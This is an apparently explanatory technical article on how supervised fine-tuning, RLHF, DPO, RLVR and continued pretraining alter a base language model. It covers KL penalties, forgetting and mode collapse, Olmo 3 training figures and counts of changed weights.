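# Supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and continued pretraining: how each changes a base model and how much of that model survives

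## The three kinds of training and what it means for a base model to survive them

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. In the first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, the network learns to predict raw text, most of it from the web. The result is a base model. Base models are awkward to use directly, so developers train them further. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) raises the probability of answers that a model of human preferences scores highly. Continued pretraining trains the model to predict more raw text, often from one field or language. A model whose training started from another model's weights is called a derived model. How much of the base model remains in a derived model depends on the training and on what counts as remaining.

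### What a base model does with a question

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next one. The result depends on billions of stored numbers, the weights or parameters, written together as $\theta$. In one pretraining step, the training program feeds in a batch of text, looks up the probability the model gave to each token that really came next, and shifts the weights so that those probabilities rise. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. The quantity that the program pushes down is the cross-entropy loss,

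$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ stands for the model's probabilities, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for everything before it. To write text, a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats.

Nothing in this procedure rewards answering questions. A base model asked for the capital of France may well continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, since lists of questions are common on the web. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a longer example, in which two models continue the text "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then goes on to an executive order, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from a Llama 3.1 model, names Bush,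 gives the dates of his two terms and stops. The base model already had the fact, and further training changed which of many possible continuations the model produces.

### Supervised fine-tuning

An SFT example consists of a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. A chat template wraps the two in special tokens that mark who is speaking. The model then computes probabilities for the whole sequence, as in pretraining, but the loss counts only the tokens of the answer:

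$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The model therefore learns to produce answers but not users' questions. Apart from this masking and much smaller batches, the training step is the same as in pretraining. It raises the probability of exactly the tokens in the example, however unlikely the model was to write them itself. This training is off-policy, meaning that the answers come from somewhere other than the model being trained.

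Example answers now often come from another model. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute with public data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, generated most of the new example answers for its reasoning version with two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

### RLHF and the KL penalty

RLHF begins with comparisons. For a given prompt, a language model (usually one that has been through SFT) writes two answers, and a person marks the better one. The developer then trains a reward model on many such choices. This is typically a copy of the language model with an added output layer that gives a single score, $r(x,y)$. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer $y_c$ to the rejected answer $y_r$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

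$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so where the reward model scores the rejected response higher, training raises the chosen response's score relative to it.

In the last part the language model itself changes. It writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the update raises the probability of the tokens in high-scoring answers and lowers it in low-scoring ones. The training is on-policy: the model learns only from what it has just written. The objective is

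$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model optimised too far for its score produces answers that score well but read badly. The term penalises distance from a fixed copy of the language model, called the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, note that the reference is typically the model as it stood after SFT. The penalty then keeps the model close to the SFT model, and close to the base model only to the extent that SFT left the base unchanged.

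KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over possible answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

In words: draw answers from $P$, and average the logarithm of how many times more probable $P$ makes them than $Q$ does. The result is zero only if the two agree everywhere. It also depends on which distribution comes first. Suppose a base model gives two answers 50% each, and training moves them to 99% and 1%. With natural logarithms,

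$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{base}) = 0.99\log\tfrac{0.99}{0.5} + 0.01\log\tfrac{0.01}{0.5} \approx 0.64,$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{base}\,\|\,\text{trained}) = 0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 1.61.$$

If training reduced the probability of the second answer to zero, the first figure would rise only to 0.69, while the second would grow without limit. RLHF uses the first order. Its penalty is small when the model stops writing things the reference model would have written, and large when it writes things the reference model almost never would. SFT corresponds to an order with the example answers first and the model second, because cross-entropy differs from that divergence only by a term that doesn't depend on the model. A figure for "KL from the base" is hard to interpret without knowing the order.

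### DPO and RLVR

Two relatives of RLHF now do much of its work. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the comparisons and drops both the reward model and the sampling. It relies on a formula for the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, which lets the ratio of trained to reference probability play the part of the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

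Each training step takes one pair of answers from a fixed dataset and widens the gap between the two ratios. The model being trained need not have written either answer. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen answers, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected ones, and no human judged any of the pairs.

The same experiment shows how much the training objective matters when the text stays the same. Ettinger and colleagues took a development version of their 7-billion-parameter model after SFT and trained it further to imitate only the strong answers. Its average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead used DPO, which contrasts the strong answers with the weak ones, the average rose to 72.9. Apparently the strong answers were no longer good enough to copy, but the model could still learn from how they differed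 from the weak ones.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the on-policy sampling of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a program. The program compares the final answer with a known one for mathematics and runs tests for code. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, eight in Olmo 3, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If two of the eight are right, each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the group provides no training signal and the Olmo team's training code discards it. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can move the probability of a token.

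Reinforcement learning on a purely verifiable reward uses no human preferences and often no KL penalty. Ettinger and colleagues removed the penalty, citing common practice, to let the model change more freely, and they saw no instability as a result. Runs without the penalty therefore aren't covered by the argument that reinforcement learning preserves the base model because a penalty keeps the model close to it.

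### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining applies the original pretraining loss to every token of the new text. The learning rate is hard to set because most developers have lowered it to a small value by the end of pretraining, and a model trained further at that rate adapts poorly to new material. Raising the rate helps the model learn but also makes it forget more of what it knew. The standard recipe is therefore to raise the rate to near its old peak, lower it again during the run, and mix in some of the original data to limit forgetting, which is called replay.

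Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, tested this recipe on hundreds of billions of new tokens. Their 405-million-parameter models matched, on average, models trained from scratch on all the data together, with 5% replay when moving between two English datasets and 25% when moving from English to German. A 10-billion-parameter model also matched its from-scratch counterpart, though only on the easier shift between English datasets.

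Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, adapted Nemotron and Qwen3.5 models to legal text and to German, and found that replaying a larger fixed share of old data reduced forgetting but weakened adaptation. Their alternative selects texts for each batch by score from a single pool of old and new data. An old text's score depends on how far the model's loss on it has risen above the base model's loss, so the method replays text the model has begun to forget. This requires old data, and Qwen's is not public, so they substituted Nemotron's, which protected Qwen's benchmark scores less well than its general prediction loss. Anyone who continues training an open-weight model whose original data is secret also has to find a substitute for that data to use this method.

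### How much training each stage involves

The Olmo 3 report gives figures for every stage of the 7-billion-parameter model. The Think version writes out its reasoning, and the Instruct version is for ordinary chat. RL-Zero is trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT.

| Stage | Data | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
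| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| SFT, Think | 45.4 billion tokens | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| DPO, Think | 150,000 pairs | 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| RL, Think | 104,869 prompts; 1,400 steps | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| SFT, Instruct | 3.4 billion tokens | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| DPO, Instruct | 260,000 pairs | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| RL, Instruct | 171,950 prompts; 450 steps | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
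| RL-Zero | 13,314 prompts; 2,000 steps | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

Midtraining is a shorter run on selected text after the main pretraining run. It already resembles continued pretraining, because the team raised the learning rate about sevenfold after it had fallen to 3 × 10⁻⁵ by the end of pretraining.

SFT can involve a large amount of text. The Think version of Olmo 3 trained on 45 billion tokens during SFT, nearly as many as in its long-context stage. By comparison, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for RLHF, used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 Think's learning rate for SFT was a sixth of the pretraining peak, while its rate for DPO was almost 4,000 times lower than that peak. Prompt counts understate the amount of text used in reinforcement learning because the model writes the training text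 itself. With 64 prompts per step and eight answers to each, 1,400 steps produce about 717,000 answers. At the average length reported for Olmo's reasoning models, more than 10,000 tokens, those answers total over seven billion tokens, but each answer receives only one score.

### Six senses in which a base model can survive

In the most literal sense, how much of a base model survives depends on how many of its weights changed and by how much. In a second sense, it depends on whether the derived model still assigns about the same probability to the same text. A model can survive in one sense but not the other. Swapping two units inside a layer, along with all their connections, changes the stored weights but leaves every output the same. Small weight changes can also noticeably change what the model does. The DPO stage of Olmo 3 Think made roughly 1,200 updates at a very small learning rate,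 and the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 67.8 to 75.1.

A base model can also survive in a third sense, by keeping its knowledge and skills. The two answers about the president in 2006 share a fact and differ in almost everything else, so knowledge can outlast a large change in outputs. Training can also damage one skill while leaving others mostly intact. Clay and colleagues took Olmo 3 after SFT and continued with reinforcement learning on 100 mathematics prompts, using random numbers as rewards. By step 400, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had dropped from 86% to about 32%. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from about 65% to 62%, and a test of instruction-following from 79% to 77%. Whether the base model's abilities survived this run therefore depends on the test used. With random rewards on 10,000 prompts of mixed kinds, all three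 scores collapsed.

A fourth sense of survival is that the model keeps its values and biases: the opinions it expresses, the requests it refuses, and the groups it treats differently. These could change while its factual knowledge stays the same, and training on example answers is an obvious way to change them. Ettinger and colleagues filtered their SFT data for reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. This is evidence that they worried about the data's effect on the model, but it doesn't show what that effect would have been.

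The fifth sense of survival concerns a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Patterns in these activations track properties such as whether a statement is true. A derived model might keep those patterns but use them differently. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their final trained versions and reports such a case, in which post-training changes how models read out what they represent. If so, a wrong or altered answer is weak evidence that the model has lost the information.

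The last thing that can survive is the set of traces by which an outsider can identify the base. A derived model may still be recognisable despite new skills and a new manner, which is what matters in disputes over products such as the coding model Composer 2. Traces can also point to the wrong base, because distillation, or training on another model's outputs, passes on habits of speech without passing on any weights. What a chatbot calls itself is therefore poor evidence of which base it came from. The Olmo team removed answers that mentioned other developers and added 290 prompts about the model's own identity. They remark that getting a model to identify itself correctly takes real effort when so much of its data comes from other models.

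### Stages in sequence, and labels that overlap

Nearly all the evidence about these methods comes from models that went through several of them. A common order is SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 follows this order, as does the model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which adds a final stage of distillation from several specialist teachers. Apertus 1.5 puts reinforcement learning before DPO, and DeepSeek R1 alternates between SFT and reinforcement learning, with two rounds of each. Comparing a base model with the released chatbot therefore measures the combined effect of all the stages, and attributing any particular change to one of them is guesswork.

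Checkpoints saved between stages only partly isolate each stage's effect, because that effect depends on the model the stage starts from. Ettinger and colleagues ran RLVR for 1,000 steps from both their SFT model and their DPO model. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, RLVR after SFT alone lowered the score from 45.8 to 42.7, while RLVR after SFT and DPO raised it from 48.6 to 50.2. These are single runs, and the training problems differed somewhat between them, so the reversal may be partly noise.

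Better designs vary one thing and hold the rest fixed. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) takes checkpoints of a small OLMo 2 model that differ only in the number of pretraining tokens, and trains each with SFT and then GRPO. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) changes the midtraining of a similar model, then applies the same post-training to the altered model and its control. RL-Zero models serve a related purpose because their RL training starts directly from the base model, without SFT.

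The names of the stages can also be confusing. A "base" model may already have seen instruction data before SFT. Olmo 3's had, because its midtraining deliberately included instruction data and worked-out reasoning. "Preference" data may record no one's preference, as with the Qwen pairs. In Olmo 3 Think's RLVR stage, about a fifth of the prompts are general chat. Another language model scores the responses to these prompts, so that part of the run is closer to RLHF than to checking answers.

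*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes SFT as a special case of reinforcement learning, in which the example answer receives a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ and every other answer receives zero. The identity is exact, but the reward is unusual because it is largest for the example answers the model was least likely to give, whereas a verifier gives a correct answer the same reward however probable it was.

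## Theory: how far each training objective lets a model move from its base

For a single prompt, the exact solution to the RLHF objective is the reference model's distribution with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. SFT and continued pretraining, if run for long enough, instead converge to the distribution of their training text. Most theoretical claims that reinforcement learning preserves a base model better than imitation rest on this contrast. It is hard to say how much of this theory applies to a large network trained for a limited time, often with no KL penalty.

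### The best model under a KL penalty

Take one prompt, and let $q$ be any distribution over answers to it. The RLHF objective is

$$J(q) = \sum_y q(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

To find its maximum, multiply each reference probability by an exponential of the reward and divide by the total:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

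Solving this for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Substitute that into $J$ and the reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

$$J(q) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every $q$. The KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when $q = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the one best distribution. For any two answers,

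$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\;e^{(r(y)-r(y'))/\beta}.$$

Two answers with equal rewards therefore keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model, and an answer with zero probability in the reference model stays at zero.

Suppose a base model, which is also the reference here, gives answer A a probability of 0.70, B 0.25 and C 0.05. B and C are both correct and get a reward of 1, while A gets 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, the formula multiplies the probabilities of B and C by $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and leaves A's unchanged. Dividing all three by their total, 2.92, gives the second row below. The last column is in nats, the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms.

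| Model | A | B | C | B : C | KL(new‖base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 5 : 1 | 0 |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 5 : 1 | 0.45 |
| KL penalty, $\beta \to 0$ | 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 5 : 1 | 1.20 |
| SFT on examples that always say C | 0 | 0 | 1 | none left | 3.00 |

As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the base model with its wrong answers removed. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls this the filtered model and proves that, of all distributions that are always right, it is the closest to the base. Its distance from the base is minus the logarithm of the base model's success rate, here $-\log 0.30 = 1.20$ nats. A model that always answered B would be 1.39 nats away.

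Standard language models give every possible text some probability above zero, as Dymetman assumes, so the point about zeros has little practical force. With rewards between 0 and 1, the formula can multiply a very small probability by up to $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$ but 72 billion at $\beta = 0.04$. If the base model answered a prompt correctly once in a billion tries, the optimal model at $\beta = 0.04$ would answer it correctly 99% of the time. The optimal model can therefore favor answers the base would almost never give. Sampling is the tighter constraint, because a training run that draws eight answers per prompt will almost never draw the right one, which leaves no correct answer to reinforce.

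### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the evidence for each answer, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. In the example, the evidence favours B over A by a factor of 7.4, which turns prior odds of 0.36 to 1 into posterior odds of 2.6 to 1. A smaller $\beta$ makes the same reward count as stronger evidence. Training approximates the posterior because maximising $J$ is the same as minimising the divergence from $\pi^*$.

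Korbak and colleagues conclude that the success of RLHF comes from minimising a divergence from a target distribution, and that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for it. They argue that maximising reward alone puts all the probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward is perfect and the model explores every possibility. Methods that minimise such a divergence without reinforcement learning also work about as well as RLHF. The argument fits RLHF better than RLVR. A reward model gives finely graded scores, so ties at the top are rare and the unpenalised optimum is a single answer. A program that marks answers right or wrong produces many ties, so the unpenalised objective has many optima, including some that keep the base model's full variety of right answers.

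They also list a regularity that their account left unexplained: during RLHF, reward rises roughly as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The formula partly explains this. For small shifts, raising average reward by $\Delta$ requires a KL of at least about $\Delta^2/2V$ nats, where $V$ is the variance of the reward under the reference model, so the largest possible gain grows as the square root of the KL. In the worked example $V = 0.21$, so a KL of 0.45 nats should allow a gain of about 0.43, and the exact figure is 0.46.

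### How DPO follows from the same formula

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the formula in the other direction. If every reward function has an optimal model, then an optimal model also reveals its reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which is far too expensive to compute. But Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on the gap between two rewards, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels:

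$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model in training and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss. If judges prefer B to A 73% of the time, prefer C to A equally often, and split evenly between B and C, their preferences match the Bradley-Terry rates for rewards of 0 for A and 1 each for B and C. With $\beta = 0.5$ and enough comparisons, the DPO loss is then lowest when the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.24, 0.63 and 0.13, the same probabilities that penalised reinforcement learning reaches.

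DPO's optimum has the same anchor as RLHF's, but training on a finite set of preference pairs enforces it only loosely. If one answer beats another in every comparison, the loss keeps falling as the gap between them widens, and it never reaches a minimum for any positive $\beta$. The pairs for Olmo 3 Think are close to this case, because the larger Qwen model always wrote the chosen answer and the smaller one the rejected answer. The very low learning rate and short run probably did more to limit drift there than the reference model in the loss did. The loss also depends only on the difference between two ratios, so it can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one declines faster. The freed probability can go to texts that appear in no pair.

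### Imitation has no anchor

SFT and continued pretraining both minimise $\mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\,\|\,\text{model})$, so their target is the distribution of the training set, as Korbak and colleagues note of supervised training in general. The base model is only the starting point and does not appear in the objective, so whatever survives of it does so because training stopped early, the learning rate was low, the data resembled what the model already wrote, or the network couldn't fit the data exactly.

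In the example, the worst case is an SFT dataset that always says C. At the start, imitation raises the logit of C (the raw score that the model turns into a probability) with a gradient of $1 - 0.05 = 0.95$. The average policy-gradient update under the right-or-wrong reward has a gradient of only $0.05 \times 0.70 = 0.035$, because the model seldom writes C and learns only from what it writes. The imitation gradient is 27 times as large, and it also lowers the logit of B, even though B is also right.

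With long answers the gap could be much wider. If the base model gives each token of a 1,000-token example a probability of 0.7, a model that had memorised the example completely would be 357 nats from the base on that prompt. But a base model that gets the prompt right 30% of the time needs to move only 1.20 nats to always get it right. These figures are limits rather than forecasts, because actual SFT stops far short of complete memorisation.

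How far a model moves depends on the source of its training answers as well as the loss function. If we sample answers from the base model, discard the wrong ones and run SFT on the rest, the target becomes 0.83 for B and 0.17 for C, which is the filtered model again. SFT moves the model far from its base when the answers come from a source that differs greatly from the base, as is often the case when another company's model wrote them.

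### Reinforcement learning without a penalty

Without a penalty for moving away from the base model, a right-or-wrong reward has no unique optimum. Dymetman points out that every distribution that is always right scores 1, whether it keeps the base model's five-to-one ratio of B to C or answers C every time. If this kind of training stays close to the base model, the reason must be the path that training takes.

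Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer a theorem about that path. They split each round of policy-gradient training into two moves. Sampling from the current model and keeping the right answers produces the current model's own filtered version, which is the closest always-right distribution to it. The update then moves the model towards that nearby target by raising the probability of those answers. If training repeats the two moves to convergence, they argue, it reaches

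$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $P^*$ is the set of always-right distributions and $\Pi$ is the set of distributions the network can represent. Among all the perfect models within reach, training would find the one nearest to where it began. In the worked example that is 0.83 and 0.17, with no penalty.

The proof assumes a finite set of answers, a reward of 0 or 1, and a set $\Pi$ that contains an always-right model and forms an exponential family with full support. Roughly, this last condition means that log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term, and that every answer keeps some probability. Each update must also match its target exactly, or with errors that add up to a finite total over the whole run. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't in general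 form an exponential family. Full support also conflicts with the existence of an always-right model if both are taken literally, because a model that gives every answer some probability will sometimes be wrong, so the theorem makes sense only as a claim about a limit.

The condition on errors is the one that fails most clearly. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out what happens when training follows the policy gradient in very small steps and each answer has its own logit. For two right answers, with $\mu$ as the current success rate, their equation becomes

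$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_B}{p_C} = (1-\mu)(p_B - p_C).$$

The right side is positive whenever B is ahead, so B's lead grows even though the rewards are equal. This happens because the model samples B more often, which gives B more reinforcement. Solving the equation from the worked example's starting point gives a ratio of 19 to 1 when the success rate reaches 90% and about 60 to 1 at 99%, and in the limit only B remains.

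This is consistent with the theorem. Three answers with free logits do form an exponential family, but small gradient steps never come close to matching the filtered target at each round. The mismatch here shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, and the sum of such terms is infinite, so the theorem's error condition fails. The result also depends on how step size is measured. A natural-gradient update, which measures steps by the change in the distribution instead of the logits, would hold the ratio at 5 to 1. Ordinary neural network training matches neither case exactly.

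A KL penalty changes the objective, and with free logits the new optimum restores the 5 to 1 ratio, so Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse follows whatever the regularisation is too strong. Losing the ratio also doesn't move the model far from the base in KL terms. At 90% success the unpenalised path is 0.85 nats from the base, and the minimum for that success rate is 0.79. At the end of the path, where the model always answers B, the distance is 1.39 nats, less than half that of the model that SFT taught to say C. This example therefore supports the weaker claim that on-policy training tends to stay near the base model, but not the claim that it keeps the base model's proportions. If there were thousands of rare right answers, collapsing onto one would move the model much further from the base.

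The theorem is also about minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{base})$, but the best predictor of forgetting in the accompanying experiments, which were run without a KL penalty, was the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{base}\,\|\,\text{new})$. In the worked example, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{base}\,\|\,\text{new})$ is infinite for any model that never answers A, so it can't distinguish the filtered model from the SFT model.

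### A model with one old behaviour and one new one

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, study forgetting in a much simpler setting. Their model has an old behaviour with weight $w$ and a new one with weight $1-w$, each a bell curve over possible outputs. They give the model the correct shape for both curves, so it only has to learn how often to use each.

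SFT on new examples alone minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{model})$. If the two curves don't overlap, the loss is $\log\frac{1}{1-w}$, where $w$ is the weight on the old behaviour. This is 2.30 when $w$ is 90%, 0.69 at 50% and zero at 0%. Any weight on the old behaviour adds to the loss, so training drives that weight to zero even though the model represents the old behaviour perfectly. Overlap between the curves slows this down, but the weight still ends at zero. If old examples make up 5% of the training data, the old behaviour instead ends with exactly 5% of the weight.

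They treat reinforcement learning as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{target})$, where the target contains a share $\alpha$ of the old behaviour, so the optimum is $w = \alpha$. The old curve could still drift during training, but if it starts in the right position, only outputs that could belong to either curve can move it. Their bound on this effect contains the factor $e^{-\delta^2/8}$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the centres in standard deviations. The factor is 0.61 at a distance of 2 and 0.01 at 6, so training on something very different from the old behaviour hardly moves the old curve.

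This comparison gives reinforcement learning a target that contains the old behaviour and gives SFT one that doesn't. That difference explains why only SFT forgets. The order of the KL divergence doesn't, because either order reaches zero only when model and target agree. SFT trained on the same mixture would also keep $\alpha$, and reinforcement learning with a target made only of new behaviour would also forget everything old. A KL penalty gives some reason to assume that the target contains the old behaviour, because $\pi^*$ never removes an answer completely. Without a penalty, there is no such reason. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan find something similar when they analyse TTT-Discover, a method that keeps training a model on its own attempts at one hard problem. If its KL penalty is too weak, the old behaviour can still vanish, even with on-policy samples.

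Small batches can also miss the old behaviour entirely. If it has fallen to 1% of outputs, 53% of batches of 64 samples will contain no example of it, and the update then works as if only the new behaviour existed. Drawing 5% of samples from stored examples of the old behaviour reduces that share to 2%. This replay leaves the average update unchanged if the update is corrected for the altered sampling.

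### Penalties close to zero

The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the base model. Dymetman calculates that aiming for 90% success requires a $\beta$ of 0.23 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. Many recipes use a much smaller $\beta$ or no penalty at all. *SAGE* (2026) lists several methods from 2025 that remove the penalty from RLVR, reduce it during training or replace it with another divergence, in most cases to keep the model exploring.

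A small penalty does little to preserve variety. In the worked example, dropping C and always answering B adds 0.18 nats to the divergence. At $\beta = 0.04$, that raises the penalty by only 0.007 of the reward for a right answer, a difference that noise in the reward could easily hide. *ARMOR* (2026) diagnoses the same problem in actual training runs, where the reference was the best model so far, not the original base. Models narrowed onto a few shortcuts with little increase in the penalty, while the divergence in the other order, from reference to trained model, rose much higher.

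Dymetman shows how far the narrowing can go in a language with three tokens and sequences three tokens long, where a sequence is right if its first and last tokens match. The base model is right about 35% of the time. The trained model chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it can't represent the filtered model. At $\beta = 0.2$ it put 97% of its probability on three of the nine right sequences, those that repeat a single token. At $\beta = 0.1$ it put 97% on one of them. Dymetman mainly blames the model's limited memory, but this can't explain the narrowing from three sequences to one. The limited model could have kept all three in their base proportions and always been right. The objective gives that mixture a higher score than any one sequence alone, but gradient ascent failed to find it. A version with enough memory to represent the filtered model also collapsed at small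 $\beta$, and starting from a solution at a larger $\beta$ reduced the collapse substantially.

A strong penalty for moving away from the reference model works well only if that model is already good at the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tests penalty values from 0.001 to 0.3 on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. On the PantryPlan task, the largest penalty kept diversity at 0.93, compared with 0.91 in the starting model, and at least one of eight sampled answers was right for 82.5% of problems. On MathIR, the same penalty limited that share to 20.7%, while a method that replays past right answers reached 81.6%.

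### Flawed rewards, shared weights and noise

In Bayesian terms, the reward is evidence, and the formula gives a flawed reward the same weight as an accurate one. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses RLVR with a checker that makes mistakes. Without a penalty, the share of wrong answers goes to zero or one. With any positive $\beta$, it settles at a stable value in between, so the penalty prevents both total failure and total success. For learned reward models, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites an earlier finding that a KL penalty increases the measured reward at a given distance from the starting model, but doesn't give people more of what they wanted. It adds that, in practice, the penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at the same distance.

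The formulas also treat each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them. If a model were a table with one row per prompt, training on mathematics would leave its translations unchanged under any objective, including the SFT run that always answers C. Networks forget untrained tasks because the weights are shared, which the formulas don't account for. The KL penalty doesn't account for it either, because it is computed only on the training prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanistic explanation for why a larger shift on the new task damages old skills.

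In the random-reward run by Clay and colleagues, the model lost most of its accuracy on school mathematics, although the idealised theory predicts no change. When rewards are unrelated to the answers, every answer has the same expected reward, so the penalised optimum is the reference model itself and the average policy-gradient update is zero. The damage must therefore have come from parts of real training that the formulas leave out, such as sampling noise and the clipping of updates.

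## Measurements of the weights: how many parameters change, and where

The theory describes the probabilities of answers and doesn't predict how many weights a training run changes. Anyone can count the changed weights if the developer has released the model from before and after a training stage. Reinforcement learning and DPO usually leave most weights unchanged, while SFT usually changes nearly all of them. Much of this difference comes from small learning rates and the rounding of stored weights, so the number of unchanged weights is a poor measure of how much of the base model survives.

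### Counting unchanged weights

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, define update sparsity as

$$\text{sparsity}(\theta^0,\theta^1) = 1 - \frac{\|\theta^1-\theta^0\|_0}{n},$$

where $\theta^0$ and $\theta^1$ are the weights before and after a stage, $n$ is their number and $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that aren't zero. A sparsity of 80% means that one weight in five changed. They treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than $10^{-5}$. By this count, 68.5% to 96.0% of weights stayed the same in public models trained with reinforcement learning or on preferences. In three SFT stages, the figure was only 6% to 15%.

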